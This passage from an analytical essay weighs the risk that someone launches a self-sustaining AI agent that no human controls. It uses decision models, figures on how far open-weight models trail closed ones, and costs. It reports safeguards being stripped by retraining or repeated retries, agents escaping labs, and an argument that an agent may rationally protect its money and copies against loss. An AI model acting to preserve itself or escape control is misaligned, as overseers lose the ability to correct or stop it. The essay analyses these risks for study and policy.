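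Wen also defends the project as a contribution to safety. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he argued that building such agents in the open, where people can watch how they develop, is better than building them behind closed doors. This is a claim about V, and a well-informed critic, Vitalik Buterin, rejected it within two days. Buterin co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, on which much of this work relies. He replied, "Bro, this is wrong," and argued that the longer an AI runs without human correction, the more likely it is to pursue the wrong objectives, as EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports. For now, he thinks, the result is worthless content. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reports that he also fears the risk of an "irreversible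 anti-human outcome" will grow as AI becomes more powerful.

Wen and Buterin both appealed to the public good but disagreed about the consequences. Buterin objected after the software was already public, so his opinion could only influence what happened next. If Wen had asked ten informed people beforehand and found most of them opposed, he would have had some reason to doubt his own estimate, though he might still have gone ahead.

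The early results fell well short of the announcement. Wen said that thousands of the agents were running, but he was paying for much of their computing himself. He bought server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents used them up within minutes, and he reached the limits of his personal credit cards. He was vague about which ways of earning money worked. Buterin also pointed out that many supposedly sovereign agents still depend on a few companies for their models. The harm was therefore limited, whoever was right about the long run. The three laws bind an agent only as far as its model follows them, and anyone who copies the software can write different ones.

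In 2026 Andrew Russell launched Costanza, a charity agent that he says he cannot turn off. He built it partly as a warning about AI safety. The value of such a warning is hard to estimate in advance, because the agent may achieve too little to alarm anyone, or may do real damage if it achieves enough to alarm people. A maker who is sure that the public will learn the right lesson is making the kind of estimate that the unilateralist's curse concerns.

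The results so far would discourage a careful investor from releasing an agent for profit. *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, a Manifund funding request from a developer in Poland, describes an agent that he gave $21.50 in digital currency and told to pay for itself. It entered 50 competitions for paid tasks, had no entry rejected and came first twice, once against 128 people. After a month it had earned $1.11, while its server cost about $10 a day, and it had never sold anything to a customer. This was one agent over one month. Qu and colleagues cite another that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 automatically written blog posts, and they note that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, or only some of the time.

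### Stated intentions

The clearest report of plans to go further comes from Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional. In 2026 he wrote that he had met people, some "quite well-resourced", who told him they intend to release swarms (large teams working together) of self-sovereign agents. Some see the release as a kind of performance art. Others are fanatically committed to the idea that digital computation, being only mathematics, can never be unsafe. Ball thinks such acts may one day count as crimes, or at least as "grave sins".

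Ball is reporting second-hand about unnamed people and gives no number or timetable. It is also easier to talk about releasing a swarm than to keep one running. Still, this is evidence that some people are willing to release one, and that the cost would not stop all of them.

Of the two groups he describes, the artists may accept that the agents could do harm and consider the work worth it. The people who think computation is always safe are mistaken about the harm, as the well-meaning actors in the model can be. But those actors' errors vary with the evidence they happen to see, while someone who rules out harm in principle will reach the same conclusion from any evidence. For predicting a launch, that person therefore belongs with the actors who are indifferent to harm.

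### Adding actors whom evidence does not move

The formula for the curse extends easily to a mixed group. As before, N well-meaning actors each launch by mistake with probability p. Add M actors who each launch with probability r, whatever the evidence of harm. The chance that all the well-meaning actors hold back is (1 − p)ᴺ, and the chance that all the others do is (1 − r)ᴹ. If everyone decides independently, the probability of at least one launch is

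P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ(1 − r)ᴹ.

With five well-meaning actors, the chance of a very harmful launch (V = −3) is only 0.7%. Adding one actor with r = 5% raises it to 5.6%, and adding twenty such actors raises it to 64%. At this level of harm, one such actor adds as much risk as 38 well-meaning ones.

At the milder harm of V = −1, however, a well-meaning actor launches by mistake 15.9% of the time, about three times as often as an actor with r = 5%. Honest mistakes are therefore a larger part of the problem when the harm is moderate and hard to judge. When the harm is severe enough that almost any careful person would see it, most of the danger comes from people who don't check for it.

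Better evidence affects the two groups very differently. The table shows what happens when research halves or removes the typical error of the five well-meaning actors, while r stays at 5% for the twenty others.

| Errors of the well-meaning actors | V = −1, five well-meaning actors only | V = −1, with twenty others | V = −3, five well-meaning actors only | V = −3, with twenty others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
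| As in the original model | 57.8% | 84.9% | 0.7% | 64.4% |
| Half as large | 10.9% | 68.0% | under 0.1% | 64.2% |
| None | 0% | 64.2% | 0% | 64.2% |

With only the five actors present, halving the errors removes most of the risk at V = −1. With the twenty others present, the risk is still 64.2% even with perfect knowledge. In the severe case, V = −3, lowering r from 5% to 1% does much more, cutting the risk from 64.4% to 18.8%. Reducing the number of such actors from twenty to five instead would cut it to 23.1%.

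Nobody has measured M or r, and the figures of twenty and 5% are only illustrations. The result also assumes that the actors decide independently, but a cheap new model or a much-discussed launch could encourage many of them at once. Suppose that r is equally likely to be zero or 10% for the whole group. The average is still 5%, but the chance of a launch at V = −3 falls from 64% to 44%, because half the time nobody is tempted. On the other hand, r covers a fixed period, such as a year, and people who hold back this year may try the next.

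Treating r as constant is also a simplification, because each motive responds to circumstances. The agent that earned its developer $1.11 in a month gives profit-seekers a reason not to launch one, though that figure has no bearing on public harm. Legal liability could also deter companies with assets to lose. Qu and colleagues doubt that it would deter people who act from curiosity, ideology or malice, especially if launching is cheap and nobody can trace the agent to its maker. An artist might lose interest if launches became common, or if galleries and audiences treated them as vandalism.

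With hostile actors, evidence of harm can make matters worse. Rotblat left the bomb project when he learned more about what the bomb would be used for, but a member of Aum Shinrikyo who read a convincing account of how much damage an agent could do might become more likely to release it. The useful measures against such a person reduce their ability to launch a dangerous agent or the damage it can do once it is running.

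## Whether careful actors escape the curse

Well-meaning actors, unlike reckless or hostile ones, have a reason to correct for the unilateralist's curse. Each can do so without contacting anyone, by asking what the launch would be worth if every other actor had declined it.

### Judging a launch as the decisive actor

An actor's choice changes the outcome only if nobody else launches the agent. If someone else does, the agent will be running whatever this actor decides. The actor can therefore decide as if all the others have declined.

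Supposing that all the others have declined to act changes an actor's estimate. If the others are equally well informed and have considered the same question, their refusals suggest that they saw something unfavourable. An actor with a positive estimate has then probably overestimated the most, and should lower the estimate before acting on it. In a spoiler case, where any one actor can block something good, a would-be blocker instead supposes that everyone else is in favour and becomes more optimistic.

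Economists call the same correction "bid shading" when bidders make it in auctions. Suppose a company's geologists value an oilfield at $10 million. If the company wins the auction, every rival probably valued the field at less. The company should therefore estimate the field's value given that it has won, and bid that lower amount.

In the correction Bostrom and colleagues propose, each actor launches only if its estimate is above a threshold that rises with the number of actors, rather than whenever the estimate is above zero. Measured in units of the typical error, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. The same calculation gives about 1.8 for twenty. The table shows how well these thresholds work for a harmful launch (V = −1) and a good one (V = +1).

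| Actors | Best threshold | Harmful launch happens, no correction | Harmful launch happens, with threshold | Good launch missed, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29.2% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 1 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| 20 | about 1.8 | 96.8% | about 5% | about 1% |

Four actors who use the threshold make fewer mistakes of both kinds than one actor alone. But the calculation rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that, before anyone looks at the evidence, launches are as likely to be good as bad, that the launches' values vary about as much as the actors' errors, and that those errors are independent. It also assumes that every actor knows all this, knows how many others there are, and knows that they are using the same threshold.

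The last assumption matters a great deal. If only one of four actors uses the threshold and the others follow their own estimates, the careful actor is unlikely to launch, but the chance of the harmful launch falls only from 50% to 42%.

Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that people can do the calculation in practice. Human reasoning only approximates the ideal, and people can seldom put the value of a real decision on a single numerical scale.

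### What happens when everyone is careful

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analyzes what a group would do if all its members reasoned in this way. It adapts Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 result about juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, just as an actor's launch matters only if all the others hold back.

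In the post's example of 15 actors, the launch is equally likely to be good or bad, and each actor privately receives a signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is right 75% of the time. The actors all want the same outcome, regard the two possible mistakes as equally bad, and cannot communicate.

Suppose first that everyone follows their own signal. An actor with a favourable signal who turns out to be decisive can infer that the other 14 signals were unfavourable. One of those cancels the actor's own signal, and each of the remaining 13 triples the odds that the launch is bad, which brings them to about 1.6 million to one. The actor should therefore hold back. This means that everyone following their own signal is not an equilibrium, because a single actor could do better by departing from that strategy.

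It is not an equilibrium for every actor to hold back regardless of its signal, either. If they all did, an actor could learn nothing about the others' signals from their silence. An actor with a favourable signal would still think the launch had a 75% chance of being good, so it should go ahead.

The equilibrium that the post describes lies between these two. An actor with an unfavourable signal never launches, and one with a favourable signal launches at random, with a probability of 14.5% in the example. Each silence is therefore only weak evidence against launching, because most actors with favourable signals stay silent too. One other actor's silence multiplies the odds that the launch is good by 0.92, and 14 silences divide them by three. This offsets the actor's own favourable signal, which multiplied the odds by three. The odds are then even, and the actor has no reason to prefer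 launching or holding back.

The next table applies the post's formulas to groups of three sizes and shows how often a majority vote on the same signals would be wrong.

| Actors | Launches on a favourable signal | Harmful launch, everyone follows own signal | Harmful launch, equilibrium | Good launch missed, equilibrium | Majority vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.9% | 76.3% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 10.4% |
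| 15 | 14.5% | 98.7% | 42.6% | 17.7% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 2.2% | over 99.9% | 42.3% | 19.0% | under 0.1% |

The most alarming feature of the curse is that the risk grows with the size of the group. Careful reasoning prevents that growth, but a large risk remains. When good and bad launches are equally common, the 15 careful actors get the decision wrong 30% of the time, while any one of them deciding alone would be wrong 25% of the time.

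Careful actors did much better under the thresholds of Bostrom and colleagues, where the chance of a harmful launch fell to about 5% in a group of twenty. In their model, estimates follow a bell curve, so an actor can tell strong evidence from weak, and a large group can wait for a member with very strong evidence. In the post's model, every favourable signal is equally weak, so an actor can be more cautious only by randomly holding back more often. Evidence about ownerless agents is probably closer to the post's model, because it comes mostly from short tests and a few small launches, and no amount of either would make a careful person nearly certain that a more capable agent will do good.

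The results also depend on how much worse a harmful launch is than missing a good one. Suppose it is a little over twice as bad, so an actor must be 70% confident before launching. With 15 actors, the chance of a harmful launch then falls to 12%, but the group misses a good launch 67% of the time. If a harmful launch is nine times as bad, an actor needs 90% confidence, which a signal that is right 75% of the time cannot provide. It then becomes an equilibrium for no actor to launch. Anyone who thinks a harmful launch would be hard to reverse, and a good one could wait, is in roughly this position.

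Two earlier results from Armstrong (2012), *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, help to explain why the equilibrium in the example performs so poorly. Armstrong proves that the best strategy identical actors can share without communicating is always an equilibrium. If that strategy involves chance, the equilibrium is weak, because one actor can change its probabilities without worsening the expected outcome. One of the 15 could therefore launch on every favourable signal and do no harm on average, provided the others kept to 14.5%. If all 15 reasoned this way, they would be back at 98.7%. Armstrong also notes that actors might do better with different roles. In the example, letting one of the 15 decide for everybody would cut the error rate from 30% to 25%.

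The assumption that jurors cannot communicate is an even more serious problem. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), a reply to the research on juries, extends the model to allow for communication and mistrials. It identifies general conditions under which voting according to one's own evidence is an equilibrium, and unanimity then works better than any other voting rule. This suggests that people considering a launch would gain more from comparing evidence beforehand than from elaborate private reasoning about what the others must have seen.

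### Do people make the correction?

The theory describes what rational actors would do, but many people do something simpler. Economists call a player "cursed" if the player knows how often others act but responds as if their actions had no connection with the facts. *Cursed Rationalizability* states this idea formally. A cursed actor might know that most developers have declined to launch an agent but not consider why they declined.

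*Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) describes an experiment, published by Esponda and Vespa in 2014, that tested whether people consider when their vote matters. Each participant voted red or blue alongside two computers, and the participant's vote mattered only if the computers disagreed. The computers' rules ensured that they would disagree only when blue was right, so the best policy was always to vote blue. When everyone voted at once, 22% of participants did so. When participants saw the computers' votes first, 76% voted correctly. Participants were much better at inferring the right vote from a disagreement they could see than from one they had to imagine.

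Experience and high stakes may help actors avoid the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, which found that firms were impressively rational when bidding in federal auctions. Those firms bid repeatedly and lost money when they made mistakes. But few people will launch more than one or two self-sovereign agents, and most of the harm from a bad one will fall on others.

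*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on the unilateralist's curse with 1,518 participants. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. People often went ahead when their own information made the risky option look only slightly better, even though others might know more. Some held back from options that looked good because they didn't want sole responsibility if things went badly. On balance, participants acted too often, but less so when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

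The main error seems to be that people hardly adjust their caution to the size of the group. Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, simulated one of the games on a computer, using approximations to the experimental data. Each player receives a clue with a stated chance of being right and decides whether to impose an outcome on everyone. In a group of three, the simulated players require a clue to be at least 76% reliable, on average, before they act, which is close to the best threshold of 75%. In a group of forty, their average threshold is still only 77%, although the best threshold is 96%. If people deciding whether to launch an AI agent behave similarly, they will be about cautious enough when the group is a few leading laboratories, but not nearly cautious enough when it includes everyone who can download a model.

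### When individual care is necessary

In his 2016 response to Bostrom and colleagues, Armstrong argues that individuals do not always need to make this correction, because institutions often make it for them. He draws on an idea associated with the philosopher Edmund Burke, that laws and customs reflect lessons from past mistakes. Courts, markets and universities even make use of people's biases. An entrepreneur who backs an idea that most people think worthless is probably wrong, as the curse suggests. But an economy benefits when many people try such ideas, because most failures are small and a few successes are large.

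Elsewhere, Armstrong thinks, the responsibility returns to the person who acts. When leaded petrol was introduced in the 1920s, governments could not regulate pollution effectively, so its designer should have taken much more care. Researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them defended their work with internal reviews and general arguments for pursuing knowledge. Those safeguards had developed for ordinary research, and he sees no reason to expect them to cope with a small chance of a pandemic.

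Armstrong's argument implies that the correction matters most for a developer whose agent has its own copy of the model weights and pays for its own servers. When an agent runs on a hosted model, the provider is a partial safeguard against the developer's mistake, but a self-sufficient agent has no such provider.

His advice about companies needs updating for such agents. He suggests that small companies need to worry less than large ones, because regulators can more easily restrict a small company's product after release. But if an agent can move between hosts, even one person could launch something harder to withdraw than a large company's product.

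### What others' inaction tells a would-be launcher

To use the correction, an actor has to know roughly how many others could launch, and for AI agents nobody does. If each actor believes there are four in all and uses the threshold of 1, but there are really twenty, the chance of a bad launch (V = −1) is 37%, instead of about 5% with the right threshold. If there are a hundred, it is 90%. Overestimating the number makes actors more likely to miss good launches. Four actors who thought there were twenty would miss a launch with V = +1 about 40% of the time.

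Some agents may become ownerless without anyone deciding to launch an ownerless agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* points out that an agent on a blockchain can keep trading after its owner dies or loses the keys. The owner may never have considered whether the world would be better off with an agent that nobody controls.

Actors also start from different beliefs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% put the chance of a disaster from advanced AI at 10% or more. The rest, with access to much the same research, put it lower. The survey did not cover agent launches, but people considering one probably disagree at least as widely, since they have less evidence.

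*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that such differences in starting belief do little to justify following one's own signal. That is right when silence is strong evidence, because odds of 1.6 million to one would outweigh almost any starting belief. In the equilibrium, though, the evidence is so evenly balanced that a modest difference in starting belief can determine whether an actor launches. Suppose that one of the 15 actors starts out 80% confident that the launch is good. With a favourable signal, this actor is still 80% confident after allowing for everyone else's silence, and so launches every time instead of 14.5% of the time. That raises the chance of a harmful launch from 43% to 55%. The most optimistic actor again has the greatest influence, this time because allowing for others' silence does not correct an overly optimistic starting belief.

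Would-be launchers can see that nobody has yet launched a fully self-sovereign agent, at least not publicly. This gives them one advantage over the actors in these models, who must imagine what the others decided.

How much an actor can learn from others' inaction depends on why they didn't act. Suppose an actor has a favourable signal that is right 75% of the time, and knows of ten others who have not launched. Any of the ten who seriously considered launching received an equally reliable signal and would have launched if it was favourable. The actor can't tell which of them considered launching, but can estimate the chance that each did.

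| Chance that each of the ten considered a launch | Resulting chance that the launch is good |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 0% | 75% |

The actor should almost certainly drop the idea if all ten examined and rejected it, but if none of them examined it, their silence is not evidence either way.

Even a considered refusal can be weaker evidence than the table implies. The ten may have read the same research and made the same mistake. Some may have thought the launch worthwhile but feared the blame, as some participants did in the experiments by Lewis and colleagues. Others may have had a favourable signal but stayed silent because they had already corrected for the curse. A stated objection, such as Buterin's to Automaton, is more useful than silence because the actor can examine the reasons for it.

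Much of the current inaction is probably due to a lack of means. Qu and colleagues say that no fully self-sovereign agent exists partly because it is difficult for one to earn enough to cover its running costs. People have gone ahead with what they could do. Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and Automaton were all public attempts at part of the goal. An actor would therefore be wrong to conclude from the absence of a complete version that many people have carefully considered releasing one and decided against it, or to conclude from the partial attempts that others approve of releasing one.

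Other people may be able to launch a similar agent but have no interest in doing so. Their lack of interest is little evidence about the harm the agent could do, but it can be evidence about the benefits. If a launcher expects an agent to do good by selling useful services, and companies that could easily offer those services see no market for them, the launcher has probably overestimated the demand.

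Actors who lack the means to launch a self-sustaining agent are also likely to gain them. Qu and colleagues expect more kinds of agent to become profitable as models grow more efficient and computing gets cheaper. The first actor able to launch such an agent will learn nothing about its value from the inaction of people who could not have launched one. But many of those people will soon face the same choice. If any of them would go ahead, the first actor's launch only makes the outcome happen sooner. It makes a lasting difference only if all of them would decline, so the first actor should count them when setting a threshold for launching, even though they cannot yet act.

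## Whether open weights make a release unavoidable

An actor who declines to launch a self-sustaining agent may only be leaving the decision to someone else. As more people gain access to capable models, it is tempting to conclude that one of them will launch such an agent whatever the others do. The argument for that conclusion has five premises:

1. Developers will publish the weights of models capable enough to run a self-sustaining agent.
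2. Users can remove the safeguards from those models.
3. Many actors can afford to run them.
4. At least one of those actors will launch an agent that no human controls.
5. Nobody can recall that agent afterwards.

Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only 59% sure that all five are true.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Nobody has a good test of whether a model can support itself as an agent, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers measure how long open-weight models take to match the scores of closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. Once a closed model can run a self-sustaining agent, that lag suggests how soon anyone will be able to download a model that can do the same.

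On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That gap is similar to the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds a shorter lag on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the figure was 177 days.

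A comparison across 17 benchmarks estimates a longer lag for open models, roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are mostly secret.

Public benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of open models because developers can train on published questions or close copies of them, even unintentionally. Developers also choose which results to report. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, the model was about level with closed models released two months earlier. On a set of benchmarks that CAISI had fixed in advance, including unpublished ones, it was about level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

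Private benchmarks can exaggerate how far open models lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a model scores lower if the host sets it up incorrectly.

The lag also depends on the skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months for the length of task a model can complete, which is probably the measure closest to what an autonomous agent needs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag in October 2026.

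The date of measurement also matters, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, 29 days before the later measurement. If a developer publishes an open model every three months, and each is two months behind at release, the lag rises from two months to five between releases and averages three and a half. All these figures compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. Developers may have had better models in private for some time, so the lag behind the best model in existence is probably larger.

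Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for hacking through most of 2025, so its newer figure suggests that open models are catching up. But in the comparison across 17 benchmarks, the gap has grown since January 2025. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but the other measurements give little reason to expect that.

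If developers keep publishing weights, open models would soon match a closed model that could support itself, whether the lag is three months or ten. Several developers have strong reasons to continue. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. According to Mozilla, a major American laboratory resumed publishing weights in the summer of 2026, while Washington debated a ban and decided against it. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models' hacking abilities reportedly leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

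One developer's caution does little to hold the others back. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that each developer decides for itself whether to publish. In 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for extra testing, retrained a copy to behave maliciously, and published the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's standard also becomes easier to meet with every release, because each new model raises the level of danger against which later models are compared.

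Some developers have become more reluctant to publish their models' weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through a hosted service. Alibaba publishes the weights of many models but did not publish those of Qwen3-Max. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Somebody has to pay for training a model that others can then use for free. Alexander also doubts that open-weight AI will last, because he expects governments to ban it after the first serious attack that relies on it.

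The first premise is therefore likely but not certain. It would be true if just one developer published one sufficiently capable model, even if every developer stopped publishing the next day.

### Whether safeguards survive

Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to comply with harmful requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such tampering. Casper and colleagues report that these defences often withstand retraining on thousands of examples or more in their inventors' own tests. When other researchers attack them, even the best defences last only several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

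A defence that withstands several thousand steps of malicious training might still not help much, since Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. *A Few Steps Further*, a May 2026 paper, examines why defences erode as malicious training continues.

The evidence varies in quality. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis in the field, with attacks and measures differing so much between studies that results are hard to compare or reproduce. To provide a common standard, it tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Casper and colleagues found only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against malicious retraining before release. Even so, Özcan and colleagues count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed.

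A user may not even need to retrain the model. When UK AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

A more promising defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and some of the resulting models withstood thousands of steps of retraining. Filtering the data works better for whole fields of science than for general behaviour such as refusing requests, and a version tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. A model trained this way can still answer questions about a dangerous subject if a user supplies a textbook.

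Filtering of this kind would do little to prevent self-sustaining agents. Such an agent has to write software, plan ahead, find customers and manage money, and people download models because they can do these things. A model also wouldn't normally refuse a launcher's instruction to support itself through lawful work, so an agent could escape human control with every safeguard intact. The second premise is well supported, but it matters mainly for agents that support themselves through crime or that someone releases to do harm.

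### What it costs to keep an agent running

Running a large model costs money even when downloading it is free. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored compactly, at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, about ten times the memory of an Nvidia H200 data-centre chip. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), the model came second on a benchmark of office work in July 2026. It averaged nearly an hour per task, cost more to run than the closed model Claude Opus 4.8, and cost about ten times as much per task as its predecessor.

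Other open models are much cheaper. UK AISI had several models attack a simulated company network and estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far into the network as Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did not. Many thousands of people could afford any of these runs.

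A given level of ability also falls quickly in price. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The third premise therefore holds for launching an agent, but keeping one running takes a continuing income.

That income limits how many agents can keep running. Let R be the total that all ownerless agents can earn in a day, and c the daily cost of running one. If they have no other source of money, at most R/c of them can keep running. If R is $10,000 and each agent costs a dollar an hour, or $24 a day, the market can support at most 416 agents. If each agent uses a model ten times as expensive, it can support only 41. An agent using a larger model can keep running only if the model's greater skill earns enough extra money to cover its extra cost.

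In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball expects agents doing freelance work to bid down prices until they earn only a "subsistence" income. Copying makes this more likely, because an agent with money to spare can start another copy that competes for the same customers, and this can continue until no agent has money to spare. Agents with owners will compete for those customers too. They can use the same models, and their owners can sign contracts, pass identity checks and take responsibility for mistakes, so an ownerless agent might struggle to find work that an owned one wouldn't do better.

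Outside money can suspend this limit for a while. If each agent costs $24 a day, a launcher with $1 million could support a thousand of them for about six weeks, even if they earned nothing. Crime could remove the limit for longer. Ball thinks many self-sovereign agents will turn to crime because it sometimes pays better than honest work. An agent that steals computing power doesn't have to cover c, so the limit on its numbers is how quickly the victims notice.

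Falling prices let more agents survive. If running costs drop to a tenth and R stays the same, ten times as many can. Ball calls it "deeply unclear" how large this population will become, and describes some futures in which independence is profitable for few agents and others in which agents spread on a vast scale.

### Whether someone will launch one, and whether anyone can stop it

The attempts so far, from Truth Terminal to Automaton, leave little doubt that some people will launch agents with as much independence as the technology allows. Researchers are also designing the commercial systems that such agents would need. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes giving AI agents their own cryptocurrency wallets and identities "independent of any human operator". It describes a market in which agents build reputations and make binding agreements. The market is intended for honest trade, but it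 would also make it easier for dishonest agents to operate without an owner.

The fifth premise is the weakest, because it is easy to confuse a model with an agent running on it. Nobody can recall published weights, but people can often stop a running agent, especially one that depends on a single host. Ball thinks a swarm split among dozens of cloud companies, with several different models working together, would be extremely hard to dismantle.

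Even completely shutting down one agent would leave the weights in circulation, so the same person or someone else could launch another. Anyone trying to keep such agents from running would have to keep shutting them down indefinitely. That is a heavy burden, but society already carries similar ones. Police reduce fraud by stopping the people who commit it, even though they cannot erase the knowledge of how to do it.

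### Ball's case that a ban would not help

Ball argues that self-sovereign agents are inevitable, and open weights are only part of his case. Customers pay for many of the abilities such agents need, so developers will keep improving them. It may also be rational for an agent, conscious or not, to protect its money, computing power and copies if losing them would frustrate a long-term objective. Careful training could make one company's agents less likely to become self-sovereign, but no one can impose such training on every developer.

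Ball describes three ways in which the first such agents could appear. They might escape while a company is training or testing them, break out of a commercial service, or somebody might release them on purpose. A ban on open-weight models would at best block the last. He concludes that neither a ban nor any other regulation would solve the problem, and adds that inevitability might even be a reason to want more open models, for self-defence.

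He is right that a ban could not rule out a launch. Existing copies would stay in use, and a national ban would bind only that country's developers. If only American developers stopped publishing weights, the best open-weight model would still be Kimi K3.1 Pro. If only Chinese developers stopped, Amazon's Ergo would remain, which is only about three months behind Kimi on Raschka's figures.

But a ban observed in all the leading countries could still make a big difference, because launchers would be limited to models published before it. Alexander points out that people with an open-weight model can use it but lack the computing power to train a better one, as a leading laboratory could. The gap between the models available to launchers and those available to defenders would widen each year. An agent running on a closed model could still escape, but unless it took its weights with it, its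 developer could shut it down, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident.

Ball's claim of inevitability concerns only whether these agents will exist. He says that laws and institutions will shape their incentives, and so influence how many do useful work and how many turn to crime.

### How much time the closed lead provides

Alexander is less worried by the same lag. In Astral Codex Ten, he estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, and he expects the gap to last. If closed models turn out to be safe and open ones dangerous, he argues, the closed models will have six months to warn people, prepare for the danger and work out a strategy. He thinks the defenders will keep the advantage after that too.

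UK AISI reasons similarly about hacking, where its figures put open models four to seven months behind closed ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. At that lag, equally capable open models would have arrived between August and November. UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would repeat those jumps. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was still well below the newest closed models.

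The time is useful only if protection reaches people before it runs out. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could therefore have exploited the faults before users received the fixes.

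Alexander's argument is also in tension with his view that the public hates preparing for a threat and loves reacting once it has struck. He expects little action before the first disaster and a great deal after it, but a ban at that point would come too late for any dangerous model that was already public. He replies that early disasters will probably be small, since AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He makes an exception for a superintelligent AI, which he thinks people must prepare for in advance because it would hide its intentions until it was ready.

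Self-sustaining agents may give less warning than his reply assumes. An agent that earns 5% less than it spends eventually shuts down, while one that earns 5% more can save up and start a copy. A slightly better underlying model or slightly cheaper computing could therefore turn a series of harmless failures into a growing population. Observers would have to watch how close agents are to covering their costs, because they could learn little from the harm done so far.

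The lead that closed models have over open-weight ones does not help defenders when a model escapes from one of the most advanced laboratories. The models that broke into Hugging Face were closed, and at least one was unreleased, so defenders had no better models to prepare with.

### Whether, when, how many and how capable

People who call a release unavoidable may mean that at least one will happen, that one will happen soon, that many will happen, or that the released agents will be powerful. Evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for another.

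A launch will almost certainly happen eventually if even a few people might attempt one and the danger never ends. Suppose each actor independently launches at a rate of 0.001 a year, which is roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance each year. With N actors, the combined rate is 0.001N a year, and the average wait for the first launch is 1,000/N years. The chance of at least one launch within t years is 1 − e^(−0.001Nt).

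| | 100 actors | 1,000 actors |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first launch | 10 years | 1 year |
| Chance of a launch within 1 year | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| Chance within 5 years | 39.3% | 99.3% |
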